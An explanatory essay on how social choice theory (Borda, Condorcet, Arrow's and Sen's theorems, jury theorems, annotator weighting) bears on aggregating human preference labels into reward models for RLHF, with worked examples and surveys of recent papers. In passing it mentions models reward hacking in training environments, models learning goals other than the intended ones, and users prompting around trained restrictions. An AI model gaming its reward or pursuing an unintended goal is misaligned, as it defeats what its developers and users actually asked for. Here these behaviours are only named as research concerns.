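# Social choice theory applied to aggregating preferences for AI training

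## How comparisons become a reward, and the voting terms needed

Large language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it answers people usefully and within limits the developers choose. Much of what developers want is easier to recognise in an answer than to write down as a rule, so they ask people to compare answers and train the model on the results. The people who make these comparisons are called annotators.

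Annotators disagree, sometimes because they are hasty or careless and sometimes because they have different views of what a good answer is, such as how blunt to be, whether to take a side, or when to refuse. Training produces one model, so it has to combine their conflicting judgments into a single objective. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one collective decision, has dealt with this kind of problem since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies the theory to model training.

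### From a label to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer takes a prompt x, samples two responses y and y′ from a model, and shows both to an annotator, whose choice of the better one is the label. Sometimes annotators rank a longer list, which developers often split into pairs. The labels for any pair reflect a population share, P(y ≻ y′), which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′.

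Next the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each response a score r(x, y). To connect scores with labels, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(β × (u(y) − u(y′))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here u(y) is the utility of a response, a number for how much people value it, and the sharpness β sets how reliably the better response wins. When fitting a reward model, developers set β to 1 and let r take the place of u. Each label, recording that y⁺ beat y⁻, then adds this much to the loss:

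log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

The loss for a label is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if the winner is 2 points behind. Fitting means choosing the scores that minimize the total loss. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on a single pair. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is 0.6. The gap therefore reflects the size of the majority but not who was in it, because the loss has no variable for the annotator. Three people who always choose y and two who always choose y′ produce the same gap as five people who each choose y 60% of the time.

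The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to each prompt. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. This penalty keeps the new policy from drifting too far from the old one, and a small weight λ means strong optimization. (Halpern and colleagues write the weight as 1/β, using a different β from the sharpness above.)

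If the developer could adjust the probability of every response freely, the best policy would have a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

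When λ is small, the exponential can turn a modest split among annotators into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose the reference policy produces both responses in the 60–40 pair equally often. With λ = 1, the trained policy gives the majority's choice 60% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the majority's choice 98% of the time. The result also depends on the reference policy. If it produced the majority's choice only 1% of the time, the same training at λ = 0.1 would raise that to about 37%.

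Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as λ log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that cancels in each comparison. The developer then minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss directly over the policy.

### Human comparisons in 2026 training

Reward now comes from AI feedback and automatic checks as well as human comparisons. With AI feedback, a model compares or grades the responses, usually against written instructions. With automatic checks, a program tests the response, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Developers publish little about how they mix these sources, but what they publish shows that they still use human comparisons.

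In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that post-training aims to align the model's behaviour with a constitution, its written statement of the values the model should have. Part of the card covers reward hacking in reinforcement-learning environments, where models collect reward without doing the intended task. Comparisons by paid workers are therefore one of at least three influences on the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary for the next release and the earlier ones.

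Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), an EU disclosure form covering Claude Opus 5, lists text and image preference data used during reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether people or models expressed the preferences. It adds that chats may be used for training when a user sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an older model, does identify the source, listing "human-preference data" as a type of post-training data separate from reinforcement learning data.

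OpenAI's documents are less clear on this point. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and attributes part of the improvement in alignment to changes in grading during that training. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, user interactions and synthetic data from OpenAI's own models, but does not mention preference comparisons. This omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not use them, because the form covers where data came from, and "data from vendors" could easily include comparisons.

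Neither company's summary gives the share of the training signal that comes from human comparisons, so outsiders don't know how much weight they carry in a frontier model. The comparisons presumably matter most where no program can check the answer, as with tone, refusals or politics. AI feedback doesn't remove the aggregation problem either. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself produced by aggregating preferences over principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

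### The voting terms, on five annotators

Consider a prompt that asks about a disputed policy, such as rent control, and three possible responses. Response A sets out both sides, B argues one side, and C declines to answer. Five annotators rank them:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | C | B |
| Three | B | A | C |

The two might dislike partisan answers so much that they would prefer a refusal, while the three want an opinion and find a refusal useless. In voting terms, the annotators are the voters, the responses are the candidates, and a list of everyone's rankings, like this one, is a preference profile. An aggregation rule turns a profile, or comparisons drawn from it, into a single ranking, score or policy.

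The pattern is that of an example in Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, where five people rank colours: red corresponds to A, blue to B and green to C. Asking the five annotators about each pair in turn gives these shares:

| Pair | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| B over A | 60% |
| A over C | 100% |
| B over C | 60% |

B beats each of the others by majority. A response that does so is called a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on majority voting in 1785. A profile can have at most one such winner.

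The Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, is the probability that an annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn rival. A beats B 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, so if both rivals are equally likely to be drawn, A scores 0.7. B beats each of its rivals 60% of the time and scores 0.6. C beats B 40% of the time and never beats A, so it scores 0.2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count wins instead of averaging them and get 7, 6 and 2, ten times these scores. The score depends on how often each rival is drawn, which is easy to overlook when a developer's sampling procedure decides it.

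So A wins by Borda score and B wins by majority, on identical rankings. A has the higher Borda score because everyone ranks it first or second, while three people rank B first and two rank it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, but also report the classic complaint that the score favours bland candidates over distinctive ones. Maura-Rivero and colleagues side with the majority. They find it counterintuitive for a model to lean toward A here, and doubt that this reflects the group. The dispute matters for RLHF because a reward model fitted to comparisons ranks responses by Borda score under idealised conditions.

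Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A over B over C, C over A over B, and B over C over A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can reproduce it, since that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). All three responses have a Borda score of 0.5. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that in actual training, chance would give one response a slightly higher reward and the model would lean toward it, although nothing in the profile favours it. Cycles are one of the problems behind Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking fairness conditions at once.

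Rankings also leave out how strongly people prefer one response to another. Social choice theorists represent this with utilities, one number per person and response, and assume that each person's ranking follows from them. In the five-annotator example, if the two annotators value A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, and the three value B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0, average utility is 0.94 for A and 0.6 for B. If the two instead value B at 0.8 and the three value A at 0.1, every ranking stays the same, but B now averages 0.92 and A 0.46. Someone who saw only the rankings could not tell these two cases apart.

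### Where training departs from an election

In a textbook election, the candidates are few and fixed, and every voter ranks all of them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts this with preference training, where the possible responses are endless, each annotator sees only a few, and nothing guarantees which annotator judges which pair. Recording all five annotators' views would take fifteen judgments, one per person for each of the three pairs. A real dataset might have a single label for one of those pairs. If that pair is A against B and the developer picks the annotator at random, the label has a 40% chance of contradicting the majority.

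Annotators never compare most responses, so the reward model has to score them by their resemblance to responses that someone did compare. Dai and Fleisig liken this to an election that needs a way to rate any new candidate as well as the current ones. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalization: from the responses people judged to new ones, from a curated set of prompts to whatever users ask, and from the annotators a company recruited to the wider population. A voting theorem that assumes complete ballots covers none of these, so its guarantees apply to a trained model only with extra assumptions.

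An election also ends with a winner or a ranking, whereas the reward model's ranking is an intermediate product. Users interact with the policy, which can give A to one user and B to the next. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with a desirable voting property need not produce a policy that has it. The formula for the optimum shows how that can happen. All five annotators prefer A to C, so suppose the fitted scores place A 1.5 points above C, and the reference policy declines to answer (C) 90% of the time and gives A 5% of the time. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against C by about 4.5, and the finished model still declines four times as often as it gives A. With λ = 0.1, it hardly ever declines.

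## Deciding whether the labels are votes

Two annotators who label the same pair differently may disagree about a fact, such as whether a number in one response is correct, or they may want different things from an answer. Labels about a fact are evidence, and the developer should aim to get the fact right, even if that means discounting some annotators. Labels that express what annotators want are closer to votes, so discounting an annotator means discounting what that person wants. Standard reward modelling does not make this distinction. As Halpern and colleagues observe, it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single truth.

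### When the question has a correct answer

The classic argument for pooling judgments about a fact is the jury theorem, from Condorcet's 1785 work on majority voting. It covers questions with two possible answers, such as which of two responses misquotes a statute. Each of n annotators (an odd number) gets the answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

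Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) counts the ways to pick k annotators out of n. With p at 60%, five annotators produce a correct majority 68% of the time and 101 annotators about 98% of the time. Below 50% the same arithmetic works against the group. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

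The assumption of independence is the weak point, because annotators share habits. Dai and Fleisig mention two that bias preference labels, favoring long answers and favoring flattering ones. For example, annotators might all follow the same cue on half the questions and judge independently, as before, on the other half. If the cue points to the right answer 60% of the time, each annotator is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is right only 79% of the time. Adding annotators cannot raise this above 80%.

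Majority voting also gives careless annotators the same weight as careful ones. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a remedy that needs no answer key. It first treats the majority answer on each item as provisionally correct and counts how often each annotator matched it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake. In the simplest case, with two equally likely answers and equally likely mistakes in both directions, an annotator with accuracy p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). This weight is 2.20 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% annotator can outvote five 60% annotators but not six.

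Weights like these break anonymity, the usual condition in voting theory that swapping two people's ballots does not change the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether AI developers should keep that condition, since some evaluators have more experience and others may be copying their colleagues.

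With three or more responses, a voting rule can estimate the truth. Peyton Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, revived a model in which a true ranking exists and each annotator orders each pair correctly with probability p. The most likely true ranking is the one that matches the most pairwise judgments. For the five annotators who ranked a balanced answer (A), a one-sided answer (B) and a refusal (C), that ranking is B, A, C, which matches 11 of their 15 pairwise judgments.

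Finding the response most likely to be the best takes a separate calculation, because several rankings put the same response first and their probabilities add up. Each extra match multiplies a ranking's likelihood by p/(1 − p). If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and annotators are right 80% of the time, B is the best response with probability 76%. If they are right only 55% of the time, A leads by 44% to 40%. B overtakes A at an accuracy of about 59%. Young showed that, in general, the Borda winner is most likely to be the best response when judgments are barely better than chance. So if there really is a best response, the choice between the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner is partly an empirical question about how reliable the annotators are.

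Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) showed in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that Borda's rule picks the likeliest winner under at least some model of independent errors, but that the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority, does not do so under any such model. When votes are independent, the likelihoods from two groups of annotators multiply, so a response that is likeliest given each group's votes must also be likeliest given the pooled votes. Copeland can pick the same response for both groups but a different one for the pooled votes. This counts against Copeland only for someone who thinks the labels are evidence of a hidden truth.

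### When annotators want different things

Suppose A and B are equally accurate, so the annotators differ only in what they want from an answer about rent control. Over many prompts of this kind, the three pick the one-sided answer 90% of the time, and the two pick the balanced answer 90% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method treats the one-sided answer as the truth and estimates that the three are 90% accurate and the two are 10% accurate. This gives each of the two a weight of −2.20, so their votes for balanced answers count as evidence for one-sided ones.

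In a more realistic dataset, perhaps a fifth of the prompts divide people this way, and on the rest all five favour the same response, with the same 10% rate of slips. The two in the minority then appear roughly 75% accurate and get about half the weight of the others. On the contested prompts, their share of the total weight falls from 40% to about 25%. A developer could easily mistake this for quality control. Dropping annotators who often depart from the consensus goes further and reduces their weight to zero, and paying for accurate labels also assumes that a correct label exists. Even unweighted voting carries some of this risk. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups.

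Annotators can disagree because the question is vague, not only because they make errors or want different things. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper whose researchers left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Two people could agree about everything in a response and still label it differently because they understand "harmless" differently. An annotator may also have no settled preference for a label to express. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this happens often, and that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising reward models to them.

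### Tests for telling them apart

A developer can have annotators relabel a sample of contested pairs after giving them what they lacked, such as a fact-check, more time or a note about who the user is. Disagreement caused by errors should shrink, while disagreement caused by different preferences should mostly remain. The developer can also check whether the same annotators tend to agree with each other across items. If annotators each have a 60% chance of being right about a fact and err independently, any two agree on 52% of items. In the rent-control case, two annotators from the same camp agree on 82% of the contested prompts and two from opposite camps on 18%. This check requires several annotators per pair and a record of who gave each label.

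Neither test is decisive alone. A group can share a false belief, and information can change what people want. Asking the same person again after a few weeks helps with the remaining cases:

| Source of the disagreement | Same person, asked again | After more information | Across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes | Shrinks with time and care | Little pattern |
| Shared false belief | Stays | Shrinks | Often a pattern |
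| Vague question | Mostly stays | Shrinks once someone defines the terms | Sometimes a pattern |
| No settled preference | Often changes | Hard to predict | Little pattern |
| Different wants | Stays | Mostly stays | Often a pattern |

Outsiders can rarely run these checks on a commercial model. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found that after 2022 the makers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were or how those annotators were trained.

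Looking for contradictions within the labels takes less work. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a cleaning step that removes logically inconsistent labels as errors. The paper defines genuine disagreement as annotators putting two responses in the same order but grading them differently, for instance when one grades them "good" and "normal" and another grades them "good" and "bad". The step is easy to automate, but this definition excludes the split over A and B, where people sincerely order the responses in opposite ways.

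### What annotators disagree about in real data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined the individual labels behind two public datasets, which had previously been released only in aggregate. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

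To find out why, they built a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
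| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and that treating it as noise is a mistake. The table partly supports this. Errors play a part in only 14% to 24% of cases, and those are the cases where accuracy weighting makes sense. But most of the other disagreements are about length and layout rather than moral values. Where the prompt was ambiguous, annotators might well have agreed if they had known what the user meant.

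Another limitation is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. They didn't ask the annotators for their reasons, give them more information, or check whether the same people kept disagreeing. The researchers' agreement on the causes was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study is good evidence that disagreement is common and that simple error explains a minority of it, but the share that comes from lasting differences in what people want is still unknown.

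The study's second result matters more for training. In practice, a reward model has to recognise from the text alone that people will disagree, and the models Zhang and colleagues trained had not learned to. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, once with majority labels and once with every individual label. A 60–40 split should leave only a small gap between two responses' scores, so they tested whether a small gap singled out strongly contested pairs. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, and keeping the individual labels did not help.

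The scores from a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated scores partly reflected disagreement. They were 1.57 points apart for pairs of responses where annotators agreed and 1.22 where they diverged. But the gap was 0.86 where most annotators called the pair a tie, so the model still separated contested pairs more than tied ones. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response did better on the detection test, but their results of 0.55 to 0.65 are still a weak signal. Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem either, since it named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where people diverged and 73% of those where they agreed.

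### Whether alignment is a social choice problem at all

Halpern and colleagues make the simplest case for treating labels as votes. Fitting one reward function to annotators who disagree settles their disagreement in some way, and the training objective gives no reason to prefer that way to another. Social choice theory at least lets a developer see how the disagreement is settled. Conitzer and colleagues also expect it to bring fairer systems, more accurate answers to factual questions, and wider public acceptance. Their argument about accuracy relies on the jury theorem, so it too assumes that annotators judge independently. Wider public acceptance is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

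The economist John Harsanyi provided a more formal argument, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out and then criticises. If the AI system and every person maximise expected utility, people share the same beliefs about the world, and the system prefers x to y whenever everyone does, then Harsanyi's theorem implies that the system's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt the premises, because people find some options incomparable, and then no single utility number describes what they want.

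Their main objection is that when a company asks which response is less harmful, the annotator is judging how well each response meets a standard, not reporting a personal preference. Preferences "merely serve as data" for learning that standard. On this view, the labels are neither votes nor observations of an ordinary fact. But annotators can still disagree about how a standard applies, and the developer must still turn their judgments into one score. The argument does change whom to ask and how to count their answers. Most people may be poor judges of whether a joke demeans a minority they don't belong to, in which case weighting everyone equally would train the model to repeat their mistakes.

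Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest other methods, such as choosing annotators from the people a harm would affect, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders get a veto. These are good objections to adding up everyone's labels equally, but much weaker objections to social choice theory, which studies vetoes and rules that favour the worst-off as well as majority voting and sums. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish the procedure that trains a system from the standard that makes its behaviour right, and a voting rule can be a sensible procedure without being that standard.

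They want to replace a system that maximises everyone's combined preferences with many systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. One objection is that people won't agree. Their reply is that developers can use the norms people would agree to under suitable conditions, that people can run separate systems where one person's use has little effect on others, and that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on one scale for all outcomes. This reply works best for private uses. A chatbot that answers millions of people's questions about rent control is harder to split into separate systems. Someone also has to estimate what people would agree to, and has nearly as much discretion in doing so as a developer has in choosing a voting rule.

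Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on a paper written with Geoffrey Keeling, also argues that AI should be aligned with principles, and that their authority comes from the process that produces them. According to the paper's abstract, two common answers, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system serves several parties and rest on the wrong kind of justification. The paper emphasises public justification, which a voting rule alone does not provide. Two of the five annotators could reasonably ask why they should accept B, and "three people preferred it" may not satisfy them. Still, a fair process needs some way to reach a decision when people keep disagreeing, and this will often be a vote, as it is in public constitutions for AI. The argument limits the choice of voting rule and what people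 vote about, but a rule is still needed.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a developer cannot stay neutral by deferring to society's views. Society has no single aggregate view, he says, until someone decides whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each of these is an ethical decision that the designers must make in advance. The first decision can change the result. If two more people who share the minority's view join the five annotators, a three-to-two majority for B becomes a four-to-three majority for A under the same rule. Conitzer and colleagues offer tools for choosing evaluators, such as the methods that select representative citizens' assemblies, and suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. These help only after someone has defined the population to represent.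 Baum concedes that rival approaches to AI ethics face similar choices, such as whether future generations count, but his argument still refutes the claim that aggregation is neutral. A developer who doesn't claim neutrality can accept the argument and publish how the annotators were chosen.

Dai and Fleisig raise a more technical problem. They divide preference modelling into extending known preferences to new outputs and combining the preferences of people who disagree, and say that researchers have worked almost exclusively on the first. Voting theory addresses the second, but its conditions need rewriting for reward models, which can change what they mean. Their version of the Condorcet condition requires a reward model to score one response above another when its average utility across the population is higher by some margin. With the first set of utilities given for the five annotators,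 A averages 0.94 and B averages 0.6, so the rewritten condition can require a higher score for A even though a majority, three of the five, prefers B. Anyone applying a voting theorem to reward models therefore has to check that it still concerns the same property. Dai and Fleisig still keep the approach, because theorists designed such conditions for decisions with no obvious correct answer.

Finally, choosing a target fairly does not make a system pursue it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that feedback training has improved language models but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety, and point out that users can write prompts that get around the restrictions it instils. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a related worry, that a model may learn a goal different from the one its trainers intended. This objection is correct, but it describes a different failure from the one social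 choice addresses. A model that perfectly pursued the three annotators' preference would still disregard the other two. Training on a compromise that all five accept would fix that, but the model could still abandon the compromise when a user supplies the right prompt. Adversarial testing can reveal this second problem, but changing the voting rule will not fix it.

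## Choosing which fairness conditions to give up

Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, implies that a developer who trains on several people's preferences has to give up, knowingly or not, at least one reasonable fairness condition.

### Arrow's theorem

Take at least three responses and a finite group of two or more annotators, each of whom ranks every response. No rule meets all four of these conditions:

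| Condition | Meaning for annotators and responses |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Whatever rankings the annotators give, the rule returns one complete and consistent ranking |
| Unanimity | If every annotator prefers a to b, the rule ranks a above b |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the rule orders a and b depends only on how each annotator orders a and b |
| Non-dictatorship | No annotator's strict preferences always become the rule's, whatever the others think |

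*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that Arrow added the unanimity condition in a later edition of his book. His 1950 paper instead required that moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers it in the combined ranking, and that no pair's order is fixed in advance. With only two responses and an odd number of annotators, majority voting meets every condition.

A standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for a over b if the rule ranks a above b whenever all its members do, however everyone else ranks them. By unanimity, the full set of annotators is decisive for every pair.

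A group that can decide the ranking of one pair of alternatives can decide every pair. Suppose the rule ranks a above b when everyone in group G prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a. Let G rank a over b over c, and let everyone else put b above both a and c. The rule ranks a above b by assumption and b above c by unanimity, so it must rank a above c. This holds however the people outside G order a and c, so by independence G is decisive for a over c. Repeating the argument covers every pair.

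Now split a decisive group of two or more people into G1 and G2, with these rankings:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | a | b | c |
| G2 | b | c | a |
| Everyone else | c | a | b |

Everyone in G1 and G2 prefers b to c, so the rule ranks b above c. If it also ranks a above c, it agrees with G1 alone, which makes G1 decisive for every pair. If it doesn't, then c is at least level with a, so b is above a. Only G2 prefers b to a, so G2 is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Starting from five annotators, repeating the split at most four times leaves one person, who is a dictator. The three rankings in the table produce a Condorcet cycle.

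### The condition that reward learning breaks

Reward learning gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Among the five annotators, the Borda count puts the balanced answer (A) ahead of the one-sided answer (B) by 7 wins to 6. Without the refusal (C), B beats A by 3 to 2, even though no annotator has changed their preference between A and B.

A fitted reward model also reverses its ranking of A and B when the developer samples a refusal as a third response. A Bradley–Terry model with one free score per response places B 0.41 above A when fitted to only the five judgments comparing them, but A about 0.31 above B when fitted to all fifteen judgments. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained policy favours B by about 58 to 1 in the first case and A by about 21 to 1 in the second.

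Whether this is a defect depends on whether C carries information. Two annotators ranked B below even a refusal, which may mean they strongly dislike B. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by economist Eric Maskin that builds on this idea. He weakens independence so that the order of two candidates may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them, and this can single out Borda's rule. In the example, two annotators put A two places above B and three put B one place above A, so A leads by 4 to 3. A weakness of this measure is that the number of responses in between depends on which ones the developer sampled.

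Sana and colleagues also measure how badly a rule breaks independence. They remove each candidate in turn, count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order, and scale the result so that 1 means no change and 0 means every removal completely reverses the order. Borda scores 0.67 on the five annotators because one of the three removals flips the remaining pair. Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, Borda had the highest score more often than any of the other four rules tested. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of the other rules ranks candidates by head-to-head majorities, and a rule that did would score 1 in any election without ties or cycles.

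### What Mishra concludes from Arrow and Sen

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and economist Amartya Sen's 1970 liberal paradox to RLHF. Sen drops Arrow's independence condition and requires only a best option, not a full ranking. He adds minimal liberalism, which lets each of at least two people decide between a pair of options that concerns only that person. No rule can satisfy both minimal liberalism and unanimity for every possible set of preferences.

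Sen's example was about who should read a scandalous novel, but the same conflict can arise over two people's chatbots. Suppose a developer can allow one-sided answers for Ana only, for Ben only, or for neither. Ana dislikes such answers and considers Ben gullible, so she ranks "neither" first, "Ana only" second and "Ben only" last. Ben thinks the answers would do Ana good, so he ranks "Ana only" first, "Ben only" second and "neither" last. If each decides for their own chatbot, Ana's preference puts "neither" above "Ana only", and Ben's puts "Ben only" above "neither". That makes "Ben only" the choice, yet both prefer "Ana only".

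Mishra's example, about statements on a political party, doesn't produce this contradiction, because one of the three statements satisfies every condition under the rights he assigns. Sen's theorem is still valid, but Mishra's inferences from it and from Arrow's theorem are more doubtful.

Borda and majority voting both treat annotators equally, but Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and majority voting doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. This contradicts Abhilash Mishra's conclusion in "AI Alignment and Social Choice" that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating every annotator equally. Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions, which doesn't mean that no rule is best. Someone who weakens one of the conditions may be left with a single rule, as Maskin was.

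Mishra also concludes that no democratically trained model can respect every user's private preferences. Sen's conflict arises because Ana and Ben care about each other's chatbots. If each cared only about their own, the developer could respect both users' preferences. Even when they do care about each other's, the developer could reasonably let each decide about their own chatbot and override a shared preference that rests on a wish to meddle. Sen's condition is hard to apply to a single response that everyone receives, since such a response is not any one user's private matter.

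The paper then makes two policy proposals. One is that developers should disclose their voting rule, which is good advice even without an impossibility theorem. Suppose 30% of raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 wins under plurality because it has the most first places, though Mishra, who uses these numbers, names a different winner. A runoff that eliminates response 3 would elect response 1 instead, by 55% to 45%, so the choice of rule changes the outcome. In RLHF, developers would have to disclose more than the name of a rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats the loss function as what defines the rule, and the refusal example shows that auditors would also need to know how the developer sampled responses.

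Mishra also proposes aligning models narrowly with specific groups. This helps only if people within a group agree more than people in general do, because Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more people.

### How often majorities form a cycle

If there is no cycle, ranking responses by majority satisfies independence. The five annotators' majority order is B, A, C, and removing any response leaves the other two in the same order. How much Arrow's theorem matters in practice therefore depends partly on how common cycles are.

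Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, barring ties, some reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. They also showed that with n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂

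n is the number of responses, not annotators. The bound holds under "impartial culture", where each annotator's ranking is drawn at random and every ranking is equally likely. Under the Luce model, annotators tend to favour the same responses. The bound also holds there, with different constants, if the weights expressing this tendency stay within fixed limits.

The probability of a majority cycle grows with the number of responses being ranked. Three annotators ranking three responses at random produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44%. With 99 responses, it is at least about 85%. The share of triples that cycle is still 5.6% on average.

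Impartial culture describes annotators poorly, because they usually agree that some responses are bad. A cycle among responses that nobody would choose also does little harm. For both reasons, Liu and colleagues' result is weak evidence about how much reward models lose in practice. Reward models can also fail when there is no cycle. The majority preferences of the five annotators contain none, but the fitted reward model still ranks A above B when most of them prefer B.

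Measurements on real annotations would help more, but the available ones were made for other questions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark for language models. Its voters are metrics such as accuracy and running time, and a subject counts if any three of six metrics produce a cycle among any three models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed its sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples by switching the rating criterion from one pair to the next.

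*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) comes closer, using human ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot dialogues. It splits a reward model's excess loss into the part caused by failing to tell responses apart and the part that arises because no set of scores fits the pooled preferences. As the representation of responses became more detailed, the first part fell and the second rose. In a cycle where every majority is two-thirds, for example, a reward model does best by scoring all three responses equally. Its loss is then 0.693 per label, compared with 0.637 for a perfect predictor, and a larger reward model cannot close the gap. This kind of loss can also occur without a cycle, since no three scores fit the five annotators' shares of 60%, 100% and 60%.

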